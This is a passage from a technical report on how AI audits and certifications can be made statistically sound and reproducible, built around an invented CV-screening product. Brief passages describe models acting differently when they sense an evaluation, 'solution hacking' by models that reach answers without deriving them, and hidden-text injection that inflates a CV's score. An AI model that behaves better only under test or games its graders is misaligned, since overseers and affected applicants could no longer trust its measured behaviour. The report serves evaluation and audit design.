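| 4 per cent | 87% | 12% | 99% | 53% |
| 6 per cent | 24% | under 1% | 3% | under 1% |

If the rule uses the observed rate, employers and applicants bear much of the risk of a small test, because software that breaks the requirement passes almost a quarter of the time. Using the upper limit instead shifts the risk to the vendor, because software with a true error rate of 4 per cent meets the requirement but will fail a test of 400 CVs about seven times in eight.

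The upper limit is usually the better choice for certification, because the vendor is making the claim and has ways to deal with the uncertainty. It can pay for a larger test, although software with a true error rate of 4 per cent would need a test of about 4,600 CVs to have a 90 per cent chance of passing. The vendor can also improve the software, since an error rate of 2 per cent gives almost the same chance with only 400 CVs. For a rare language, there may not be 4,600 CVs to test, in which case the scheme owner would have to accept a weaker claim or exclude that language from the certificate.

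A scheme could also record a nonconformity only when the whole interval lies above 5 per cent. Software that made 28 errors in 400 CVs, an observed rate of 7 per cent, would still pass. This might suit a regulator who has to prove a breach, but it would give vendors a reason to keep the test small.

The wording must also be exact, because "with 95 per cent confidence" could refer to the upper end of the interval above or to a one-sided limit, for which z is 1.645. In a test of 2,000 CVs, the first reading allows 80 errors and the second 83.

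Allowing repeated attempts weakens any of these rules. If the observed error rate decides the result, software with a true error rate of 6 per cent has a 24 per cent chance of passing a single test of 400 CVs, but a 55 per cent chance of passing at least one of three. The International Network describes preregistration, in which evaluators document and approve their plan before they start, as best practice. A scheme could require the vendor to register every attempt and could count them all.

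Dividing the applicants into groups creates the opposite problem. If ten groups each have a 5 per cent chance of failing through bad luck, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. TS 4213 gives this formula for comparisons between classifiers, along with two corrections. The one labelled "Bonferroni" is a less strict, step-by-step version that statisticians usually call Holm's method. Two testers who both report using "Bonferroni" could therefore draw different conclusions from the same data, so a standard should spell out the procedure it requires.

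All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. If the 2,000 files are really 400 CVs in five formats each, a CV that the software misjudges in one format will often be misjudged in the others, and the true uncertainty could be close to that of a test with 400 cases. A related problem is that an interval for a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark can be wrong for its accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes the two. In tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, NIST used a statistical model that also estimates each question's difficulty. A certificate for the CV-screening software needs an interval for the wider population because it is meant to apply to future applicants.

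### What each kind of test can support

An error rate on a set of CVs is only one kind of evidence. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that auditors have to judge whether the observations a test produces are adequate for the claim. The table gives invented findings from five kinds of test.

| Method | Finding it could support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Version 4.2 made 80 errors on 2,000 CVs | Whether future CVs will resemble these |
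| Red teaming | Hidden text raised a CV's score from 40 to 85 | How often applicants will try this |
| Field trial | Over three months in 20 shops, recruiters overruled 6 per cent of the decisions they reviewed | Whether other shops would have similar results |
| Statistical robustness test | With 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 3 in 1,000 random typing errors move a CV across the cut-off | The effect of other changes |
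| Formal verification | Changing the recorded driving experience by up to three months never moves the model's score by more than 2 points | How the rest of the software behaves |

Benchmarks are easy to repeat and good for comparing products. They are the natural choice for a requirement stated as a percentage, provided the test cases come from the right population.

In red teaming, testers attack the system to find its weaknesses. If the requirement is that hidden text shall not raise a score, one successful attack proves a nonconformity. A failed attack proves much less. When 300 randomly chosen CVs produce no errors, a statistician can put an upper limit of about 1 per cent on the error rate. No such limit follows from 300 failed attacks, because attackers do not choose their methods at random and the next attack may be cleverer. An auditor should report who the attackers were, how long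 they had and what access they got, rather than convert their failures into a percentage.

Field trials test a product under the conditions in which people use it. TS 25058 recommends them when test conditions may differ from actual operation. NIST is developing a similar approach in its ARIA programme, whose 2025 pilot involved five organisations. ARIA combines expert annotation with feedback from human testers to study performance under varied real-world conditions, according to GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

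In a field trial of hiring software, however, the chain learns only how well the shortlisted drivers work, not how the rejected ones would have done. Recruiters can partly make up for this by reading a random sample of rejected CVs without seeing the software's scores. Trials also expose real applicants to an unproven product, so the chain should start by running the software in the background while recruiters make the decisions.

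Statistical and formal robustness checks both test how changing an input affects a system's output. Statistical checks sample the possible changes and estimate a probability. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen typing errors moves a CV across the cut-off, the probability that such an error would do so is at most about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Formal verification covers every input within a defined range, which sampling cannot do. Its conclusions are the strongest of the five methods but the narrowest. It suits models with numerical inputs, such as years of experience, but is much harder to apply to ordinary language, because nobody has a mathematical definition of all the ways to describe a driving job. It can also take a lot of computing power, as Owotogbe and colleagues note.

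The wording of a claim should determine the evaluation method. A claim that something never happens needs a proof or must be narrowed, while a claim that it happens to "at most 5 per cent of applicants" needs a representative sample. If a vendor offers a good benchmark score as evidence that applicants cannot manipulate the software, the auditor should record that the evidence does not support the claim, even if the score is perfect.

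### Threats to validity

A test can follow its specification exactly and still give misleading results. Researchers call a test valid if it measures what they intend and the result holds outside the test. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who follow its safety chapter to demonstrate several forms of validity, according to the International Network. A larger sample does not fix any of the problems below, because it makes an invalid test's results more precise without making them correct.

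If test cases were in a model's training data, the model can reproduce memorised answers. This is called contamination. Suppose the software makes 16 errors on 400 test CVs, an error rate of 4 per cent. If 100 of those CVs were in the training data and the software got all of them right, its error rate on the other 300 is 5.3 per cent.

Answers can also leak during the test if the system has internet access. In a submission to NIST, Hugging Face (2025), which runs a platform for sharing models and datasets, cited analyses in which about 3 per cent of benchmark questions could be found directly in public sources. Performance fell by 15 per cent after the researchers removed the leak. The fall presumably applies to the affected questions, since 3 per cent of a test could hardly lower the overall score that much. These figures are second-hand, so they are a reason to check for leaks but not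 an estimate of their usual size.

The obvious way to stop models from being trained on a test is to keep the test secret. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme called AITE, which withholds its test data from developers and starts with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes. For CV-screening software, the auditor can use applications that arrived after the developer finished training the model, so the model cannot have been trained on them.

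Cutting off internet access also prevents leaks, and the International Network recommends it where access is not essential. But if the CV-screening software normally looks up licence rules online, testing it offline means testing a different system. The tester could give the software a saved copy of the pages it needs.

A benchmark may not measure the property an audit needs to assess. A vendor might present a high score on a multiple-choice test of transport law as evidence that its software can shortlist drivers, but knowledge of the law may have little to do with judging a CV. The International Network asks evaluators to document whether a benchmark measures the property directly, is only related to it, or predicts a real outcome. It also warns that automated grading creates pressure to test whatever a machine can easily score.

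The data can mislead in a similar way. TS 4213 describes a program that must tell cats from dogs. If all the cat pictures are sharp and all the dog pictures are blurred, the program can classify them correctly by resolution. In the CV-screening case, suitable applicants in the collection may mostly have sent PDFs while unsuitable ones sent scans. The software could then score well by recognising scans, and a test drawn from the same collection would not expose the fault. The auditor can look for it by comparing suitable and unsuitable applicants within each format.

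A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score so highly that it no longer separates them. For example, TS 4213 lists published results for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, that include models with accuracies of 99.82 and 99.77 per cent. The standard MNIST test has 10,000 images, so the better model classified only five more images correctly, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

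Saturation matters less for certification than for ranking. If the requirement is an error rate of at most 5 per cent and the test cases still represent real applicants, it does not matter that every vendor passes, except that a buyer cannot use the result to choose between them. The scheme owner should still find out why every vendor passes, because vendors may have tuned their products to the test or the CVs may have become unrealistically easy.

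Language models sometimes behave differently when something in the input suggests that someone is evaluating them. Receiving two thousand CVs in one afternoon for a job at a nonexistent shop could be such a clue. A model might then follow its instructions more carefully than it does in ordinary use, so its score would not reflect its behaviour in deployment. Some models write that they suspect a test, and the International Network recommends reporting this alongside the results. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and measuring this unspoken awareness remains an open research problem.

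No one knows how to prove that a model did not recognise the test, so a standard cannot require that proof. It can require auditors to use realistic inputs, submit them through the normal route at the normal pace, search the logs for signs of recognition, and compare the results with a sample of real decisions. If the software makes errors on 4 per cent of the test CVs but on 9 per cent of real applications from the same month, the auditor should not certify the 4 per cent figure, whatever the cause of the gap.

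## Getting the same result twice on an unchanged system

Suppose the vendor freezes version 4.2 of its CV-screening software and two competent auditors test it against the same requirement. They can still reach opposite verdicts. They may sample different CVs, the language model inside the software may answer differently between runs, and the auditors may set up the test or judge the evidence differently. They need to know which of these caused the disagreement, because running every CV ten times, for example, will not correct a grader that is too strict.

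### Different test cases

Two auditors each draw 400 fresh CVs at random from the same large pool. Each passes the software if it makes at most 20 wrong shortlisting decisions, an observed error rate of 5 per cent. If the true error rate is p, the chance that one auditor passes the software is

P = sum of C(400, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(400 − x), for x from 0 to 20

where C(400, x) is the number of ways to choose x CVs from 400. The auditors disagree if the first passes the software and the second fails it, or the other way round. Their samples are independent, so the chance of this is

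P(1 − P) + (1 − P)P = 2P(1 − P)

The auditors can reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. At a true error rate of 5 per cent, P is about 0.559, and the probability of opposite verdicts is 2 × 0.559 × 0.441, or about 49 per cent. At 4 per cent, P is about 0.872 and the probability is 2 × 0.872 × 0.128, or about 22 per cent.

| True error rate | Opposite verdicts: 400 CVs, at most 20 errors | Opposite verdicts: 2,000 CVs, at most 100 errors |
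|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | under 1% | under 1% |
| 4 per cent | 22% | 2% |
| 5 per cent | 49% | 50% |
| 6 per cent | 36% | 6% |

A larger sample helps when the software is clearly better or worse than the limit, but if the software is exactly at the limit, the auditors will disagree about half the time, however many CVs they test. A stricter decision rule only changes the error rate at which this happens. If the upper end of the confidence interval has to be below 5 per cent, auditors who test 2,000 CVs each will disagree in the same way about software with a true error rate of about 4 per cent.

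A scheme should therefore specify in advance what happens when two auditors disagree. It could pool their samples and apply the decision rule once to all 800 CVs. It would have to do this whether the first result was a pass or a fail, because offering a second test only after a failure would give the vendor an extra chance to pass.

The auditors would agree more often if they both used the same 400 CVs, but partly because their results would share the same sampling error. Their agreement would show that one auditor can repeat the other's test, but the 400 CVs might still not resemble those of future applicants.

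The gap can be much larger if the auditors draw from different collections. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of AI agents by government institutes in the International Network, the group behind the guide for third-party evaluators. The exercise dates from July 2025, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). Part of it used two benchmarks, Intercode and Cybench, in which an agent solves computer security puzzles to find hidden text. One model solved 67.5 per cent of the tasks on Intercode and 10.5 per cent on Cybench. An auditor required only to "test the system's hacking ability" could report either result, so a standard has to name the collection or define the population of cases.

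### Random outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random, so the same CV can score 62 in one run and 58 in the next. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random choice favours the most probable tokens.

In the joint exercise, the institutes ran each task ten times. On Intercode, one model succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 45 of the 79 tasks, and the other model did so on 39. If an auditor had run each task only once, the results on about half of them would have depended partly on luck.

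The obvious remedy is to run each case several times and report the variation. How much this helps depends on what the auditor wants to know. If n CVs each go through the software k times, the standard error of the measured error rate is

SE = √(V_b / n + V_w / (nk))

where V_b is the variance between CVs, because some are harder than others, and V_w is the average variance between runs of the same CV. Suppose the error rate is 5 per cent, V_b is 0.038 and V_w is 0.0095. With 400 CVs and one run each, the standard error is 1.09 percentage points. Ten runs each reduce it only to 0.99 points, while one run each of 4,000 different CVs would reduce it to 0.34.

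If both auditors use the same 400 CVs, however, V_b does not contribute to the difference between their results. Ten runs then reduce the standard error of each auditor's result from 0.49 to 0.15 points. Repeated runs can therefore make an audit much more repeatable while barely improving its estimate for future applicants. A report that gives only the variation between runs will make that estimate look more precise than it is.

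Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five runs and then levelled off. Five runs is a reasonable starting point, but it isn't a general rule. If runs are independent, going from five to ten should cut the standard error due to random outputs by 29 per cent. An auditor can run a small pilot to see whether that reduction would matter.

Averaging can also hide a fault in the product. An applicant usually gets one run, so a suitable driver whose CV falls below the cut-off in three runs out of ten has a 30 per cent chance of being rejected for no reason. A scheme could set a separate limit on this, for example that at most 1 per cent of CVs may score above 60 in some of ten runs and below 60 in others. The vendor might meet it by lowering the temperature or averaging several scores for each CV. For tests of what an attacker could do, the institutes suggest considering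 a measure that counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. This makes sense because attackers can try again.

### Different answers at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which removes the random choice, but the answers can still differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why. It describes a test in which a large open-weight model from the Qwen family received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

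The differences start with arithmetic. Computers store such numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in a sum can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer is then generated from a different token.

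An unchanged system can answer the same request differently mainly because its server groups requests from different users into batches. The software splits up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. The server would give the same answers if it received the same set of requests, but an auditor controls only their own, so one who tests at noon could get different answers from one who tests at three in the morning. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is not the main cause. When its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, they got exactly the same numbers every time.

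The researchers rewrote the affected operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the normal software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. The same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode, built on this work, for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models.

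An auditor who runs an open-weight model on its own computers can use a deterministic mode. For two laboratories to get the same result, they would also need the same hardware and software versions, because a change in either can alter the model's calculations. An auditor who reaches the model through a cloud provider usually can't control any of this. And if the vendor's customers get the ordinary version, a deterministic test won't show the variation that applicants will experience.

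The experiment counted differences in wording, so its 80 answers don't imply 80 different verdicts. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace, for example, are correct. In CV screening, the effect matters mainly for CVs close to the cut-off. The auditor should therefore repeat the test at busy and quiet times and report how many shortlisting decisions changed, rather than how many texts did.

### Prompts, tools and settings

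Government institutes have run a set of exercises that come closest to a comparison between AI testing laboratories. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. The table shows their scores in per cent. The reading score combines precision and recall.

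| Benchmark | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| School mathematics, after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

Singapore's first mathematics result was 6.5 points below the American one, a gap 13 times the uncertainty that the American institute reported. The ± figures cover variation within one laboratory's test but leave out B, which in the ISO 5725-1 model is a laboratory's own tendency to measure high or low. A client who read only one institute's report could not have known how large B was.

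The institutes found the cause by sharing their code and reading one another's logs. They had set different limits on the length of the model's answers, and their programs for extracting the final answer from the text worked differently. A correct answer that such a program fails to extract counts as wrong. Once Singapore aligned its settings, its result was within 0.2 points of the American one. The American and Singaporean teams had also put the same eight worked examples in their prompts, which may explain why the British result remained slightly lower.

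In the reading test, the institutes varied their prompts on purpose. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions, while the American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer improving the prompt. The highest and lowest scores were 9.4 points apart. A basic prompt and a carefully tuned one measure different things, so none of the scores is wrong. For a finished product such as the CV-screening software, the auditor can avoid this variation by using the vendor's prompt unchanged. For a model that customers will prompt in their own ways, it makes more sense to test several prompts and report the range of scores.

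In the 2025 exercise, the institutes changed one setting at a time. Using a statistical model that covered all the variations, they found no significant effect from changing the agent's prompt or removing one of its tools, although one prompt lowered a model's average success on Intercode from 56.5 to 50.8 per cent. Higher temperatures clearly reduced one model's performance but not the other's. The second model had settings that excluded improbable tokens, which may have protected it. Two auditors who both report "temperature 1.0" may therefore have run quite different tests, so the specification has to list all the settings that control how the software picks tokens.

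The effect of one setting can also depend on another. When the institutes removed the tool for running Python programs, the agents often worked around it, for example by starting Python from the command line. But on Intercode, one model used 13 times as many tokens and the other 120 times as many. Under a tight token limit, some of those workarounds would presumably have failed, and the missing tool would have seemed more important.

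Some failures came from the test environment. The instructions for one Intercode task named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. In another task, both models failed all ten times. One agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser, probably because of restrictions in the test environment. An auditor who looked only at the variation between runs would have trusted this result most, because it never changed. A protocol should require someone to read the logs of cases that always fail and check that success was possible.

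These exercises are good evidence that small choices matter, but they do not show how often certifiers would disagree. In the pilot, the institutes met weekly and helped one another correct their results. In 2025, they divided the variations between them instead of each repeating the whole test. They also tested models on public benchmarks, whereas a certifier has to choose test cases for a particular product and decide whether it passes.

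### Agreement beyond chance

Many audit findings are verdicts rather than percentages. Suppose two auditors judge the vendor against the same 50 requirements.

| | Auditor B: conforming | Auditor B: nonconforming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A: conforming | 36 | 5 | 41 |
| Auditor A: nonconforming | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 41 | 9 | 50 |

They agree on 40 of the 50, or 80 per cent. This sounds good, but both auditors record conformity 82 per cent of the time, so they would often agree even if they ignored the evidence. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

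κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If each auditor handed out 41 passes and 9 failures at random, both would pass a given requirement with probability 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.672, and both would fail it with probability 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.032. This makes p_e about 0.705, and

κ = (0.80 − 0.705) / (1 − 0.705) = 0.32

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The auditors' agreement could have exceeded chance by about 30 percentage points, but it exceeded it by only about 10. The client would notice the problem immediately. Each auditor's report lists nine nonconformities and only four appear in both, so more than half of what the vendor has to correct would depend on which auditor it hired.

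Kappa depends on how common failures are. If the auditors had agreed on 20 passes and 20 failures, and each had failed 5 requirements that the other passed, agreement would still be 80 per cent, but kappa would be 0.60. When both auditors pass everything, kappa can't be calculated because the formula divides by zero. Kappa is also imprecise when few requirements are compared. For the 50 requirements in the example, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.70. A scheme that publishes kappa should therefore publish the table of verdicts with it, and combine results from several clients before judging its auditors.

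### Automated graders

AI models now do some of this judging, and researchers have measured their agreement in more detail than that of human auditors. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, asked three AI models to audit solutions to hard science problems for "solution hacking", in which a model gets the right answer by guessing or searching instead of deriving it. On the same 300 solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 26.4 per cent, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 25.8 per cent and GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4 per cent. If a standard allowed at most 30 per cent of solutions to be flagged, the system would pass with either of the first two auditors and fail with the third. A majority vote gives 29.5 per cent, which would just pass.

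Gemini and Claude gave the same verdict on 92.5 per cent of the solutions, with a kappa of 0.81. For all three auditors, Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two judges, was 0.62. GPT-5.2 was stricter than the other two. When the researchers tightened the instructions to help the auditors catch more shortcuts, GPT-5.2 flagged 73 per cent of solutions in a development set. A written rule can therefore increase disagreement if graders interpret it differently.

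High agreement between Gemini and Claude does not show that they were right. In the development set, their kappas against labels from experts with PhDs were only 0.53 and 0.52. Even a panel that combined the three models missed 39 per cent of the shortcuts that experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the clean solutions. In one case, the AI auditor accepted a solution's claim that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime. An expert did the arithmetic and found that the number equals 23² × 1867.

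*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs written independently to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. AI auditors trained on similar data may also share blind spots, so a second AI opinion is weaker evidence than it appears.

Seah and colleagues compared two AI judges with people who assessed the same AI agents' behaviour. Depending on the language of the task, one judge disagreed with the human verdict in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. The judges were usually more lenient than the people. In some cases, an agent started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People marked this as a failure, but a judge marked it as a pass. The testers could have prevented some of the disagreement with a rule on how to score half-finished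 tasks. The French team also shortened the judge's instructions, which had asked it to classify each task even though the testers already knew the classification.

Sometimes the evidence is too limited for auditors to reach a reliable result. *CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) gave five AI auditors the instructions for each computer task and a final screenshot, and asked whether an agent had completed the task. GPT-4o was right on 91 per cent of the macOS tasks but only 71 per cent of the Windows tasks. Agreement between auditors also fell on the harder benchmarks. The models are old, so newer ones would probably do better. But even a better model can't tell whether the agent saved a file if the screenshot doesn't show it. Giving the auditors the logs might help more than using newer models.

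A standard can require auditors to calibrate a grader, which means adjusting it on cases with known answers and then checking it on new ones. Ren and colleagues adjusted theirs on 180 expert-labelled solutions and checked it on another 120. Agreement with the experts rose from 71.6 per cent for the first single auditor to 75.4 per cent for the final panel, a modest gain for a lot of work. Only one expert labelled each solution, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed.

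*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) has a better design for this purpose. Three medical experts independently labelled 400 cases, and the researchers measured the experts' agreement with one another before comparing an AI auditor with the majority. If experts agree on only 80 per cent of cases, requiring the grader to match one of them on 95 per cent makes no sense.

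### Human auditors

No published study appears to have had two human teams fully audit the same AI system independently and then compare their findings. One reason is that there are few audits to compare. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits that look at how the parts of an AI system work together, and found that more than 66 per cent were concepts or proposals and that most had no external auditor.

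Some researchers have tried to reduce disagreement between assessors. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, warn that with many existing methods, assessors may interpret the same evidence differently. In their method, an assessor examines files such as software inventories and security scans, and follows a written guide to score each security control from 0 to 3. Software then uses fixed rules to convert the scores into risk levels.

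Huang and colleagues write that a fixed scoring guide and a fixed copy of the system fully determine the scores, but this is true only if every assessor reads the guide the same way. The software cannot make two people enter the same judgements, and neither can the fixed rules that Surve and colleagues wrote for ISO/IEC 42001. A real certification audit also involves choices that a scoring guide doesn't cover, such as whom to interview and which records to sample.

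Research on websites suggests that those choices matter. *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* (Kong and Cao, 2026) cites earlier work showing that evaluators who apply the same usability method to the same interface can find very different sets of problems. AI auditors who search the same company's files might well find different nonconformities too.

Human assessors in the government exercise also disagreed, even though they had the same record of the agent's actions. They differed on whether it was acceptable to send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some forced every case into pass or fail, while others more readily chose "not applicable". The institutes recommend settling such borderline cases before the assessment starts. They also hid the AI judges' verdicts from the human assessors, a lesson from the earlier exercise on safety in different languages described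 in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

A certification body could apply the same lessons with little extra work. Two of its auditors would separately judge a sample of the requirements and record their verdicts, then discuss any differences. If they kept disagreeing about the same requirement, its wording would probably be at fault, and the standard's writers would want to know.

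### Fixed protocols and reference systems

After the pilot, the institutes discussed registering test plans in advance. Preregistration stops an auditor from trying three prompts and reporting only the result the client likes best. It would not necessarily have prevented Singapore's low mathematics score, because people can only register choices they know they are making. A registered protocol should therefore include the code, including the program that reads the answers, and the auditor should try it on a few cases first.

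Testers will still find mistakes after testing has begun. Kong and Cao locked their prompts, settings and pass marks before testing AI models that judge repetition on web pages. They later found gaps in their checks and corrected them, but allowed only corrections that could add failures, and recorded when they made each one. An audit scheme could adopt the same rule, so that a correction that helps the client would require a new test.

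Their study also shows how to use reference material with known answers. They built 42 web pages, some of which differed only in whether they had a low or high amount of a particular kind of repetition. Their software released a model's scores only if the model put the pages in the right order, pointed to real items on the page as evidence, and gave the same valid answer in at least 95 per cent of repeated runs. The model also had to avoid giving its most common answer too often, because a model that gives every page the same score is perfectly repeatable but useless. Both small models they tested produced recurring outputs but failed other checks, so the software withheld their scores.

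A scheme owner could keep a reference version of CV-screening software with planted faults, such as misreading dates in Polish CVs. Auditors would have to find the faults before they could test real products. The faults would need to change each year, or auditors would learn to look only for those. Success with planted faults is still weak evidence that an auditor will find natural ones. Kong and Cao's results have a similar limitation, because they did not test their method on independent live websites.

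Proficiency testing extends this idea to many laboratories. An organiser sends all of them the same item and calculates a score for each:

z = (x − X) / σ

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value and σ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning and a score of 3 or more calls for action. If the reference error rate is 4 per cent and σ is 0.5 points, a laboratory that reports 5.8 per cent gets a score of 3.6 and has to find out why. The pilot exercise resembled a first round of such testing, except that nobody set a reference value.

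This would give buyers an estimate of how much results vary between laboratories, which they currently lack. A similar comparison is harder for management system audits, but an organiser could send several certifiers the same documents from an invented company, such as the Meridian Robotics file used to try out questions on ISO/IEC 42001, and compare the nonconformities they record. This would test how auditors judge evidence but not how they collect it. It would still be the first real measurement of how consistently certifiers judge the same evidence, and every certificate relies on that consistency.

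### Does repeatability make audits too narrow?

One objection to these remedies is that they favour tests that are easy to repeat over tests that find new problems. Two auditors will almost always agree on whether the vendor has a written AI policy. If they each spend a week trying to break the software, one may find that hidden text raises a CV's score while the other finds nothing. If a scheme rewards agreement, auditors will write more questions like the one about the policy. Vendors can also tune their products to a fixed test.

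The objection is correct about agreement as a goal in itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI, calls for a standard process in which auditors can choose specific methods and adjust the scope as issues emerge. It also calls for audit criteria that companies can't game and procedures that others can reproduce wherever feasible. These aims conflict if one test has to meet all of them.

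An audit can have two parts. In the first, every auditor follows the registered protocol and applies the same decision rule, so that buyers can compare products. In the second, auditors spend a fixed time looking for failures however they think best. Two auditors could find different failures in this part, but each would have to document a failure well enough for someone else to reproduce it. If an auditor reports that hidden text in a CV raised its score from 40 to 85, a colleague using the same CV, software version and settings should see a similar rise in most of ten runs.

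A reproduced failure would then count as a nonconformity even if only one auditor had found it, and the scheme owner could add that kind of attack to the next year's fixed protocol.

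## Deciding what the auditor may see and how independent the auditor must be

An auditor with a week to look for faults in the CV-screening software will find more of them with access to the vendor's logs, data and staff than with only a login. A standard therefore has to specify what access the vendor must give. It must also specify how independent the auditor must be, because an auditor with full access may still have reasons to overlook faults.

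### Levels of access

Researchers usually describe access as a scale. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect a model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Owotogbe and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access to code, documents, data and the company's own test results.

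"Grey-box", the term for the middle of the scale, has two meanings. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to logs, prompts and records of the tools a system used, but not to model internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for limited access to those internals and the ability to train the model further. If a standard required only "grey-box access", the vendor could choose which of the two to provide, so the standard should list what the auditor must be given. The findings in the table are invented.

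| What the auditor gets | A finding it could support | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Version 4.2 shortlists 36 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men in a test set | Why the rates differ |
| Logs and documents | Recruiters opened 4 per cent of the CVs that scored below 60 | Whether anyone altered the logs |
| Training data | Recruiters used to reject most applicants with career breaks | Whether the model learned to do the same |
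| Model internals | The model infers applicants' race, and this affects its scores | What recruiters do with the scores |
| Staff interviews | Staff release new versions before the test report arrives, against the written policy | How often the software is wrong |

The second row matters because vendors often point to the recruiter as a safeguard. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with a simulated AI that favoured some races over others. They followed its recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time. An auditor could not tell from queries to the software whether its users correct its mistakes.

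Deeper access can also save work. If the model gives its verdict as a single word, an auditor who can read the probability of "shortlist" doesn't have to run the same CV ten times to estimate it. However, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that while internal teams have the deepest technical access, outside researchers and users often see behaviour that does not appear in controlled tests. So even an auditor with the model's weights should read applicants' complaints.

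### A finding that queries would miss

Deleting names from CVs is not enough to support a vendor's claim that its software cannot take race into account. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested language models on anonymised CVs with one added line saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. Two of the colleges, Howard and Morehouse, are historically Black, and two, Georgetown and Emory, are predominantly white. This line alone made the models treat otherwise identical applicants differently. Whenever bias appeared in the study, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men.

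Queries can reveal this gap but not its cause. The vendor could reply that the model was responding to the colleges' prestige or location. To test the racial explanation, the researchers gave open-weight models a separate set of texts that signalled different races, averaged the activations for each group and took the difference between the averages. After rescaling, this gave a direction u that tracks race inside the model. While the model read each CV, they then moved its activations v to the midpoint b between the two groups:

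v′ = v + (b − ⟨v, u⟩)u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is how far v lies along u. The gap between the colleges shrank significantly. Karvonen and Marks accept that this does not completely isolate race as the cause, but it is much better evidence than an auditor could get from queries. Reading the models' written reasoning would not have helped, because they justified biased decisions in neutral terms.

The study also gives auditors a reason to ask for each customer's settings. In simple tests, the models showed little bias when instructed to avoid it. When the researchers added a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 per cent. An auditor who used a demonstration account without the supermarket chain's instructions could miss these differences.

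The researchers could edit activations only in models whose weights are public. A vendor that rents a closed model cannot give an auditor that kind of access because it doesn't have it. The standard must then either require the model's developer to cooperate or limit the certificate to a weaker claim.

### What clause 8.4.2 requires

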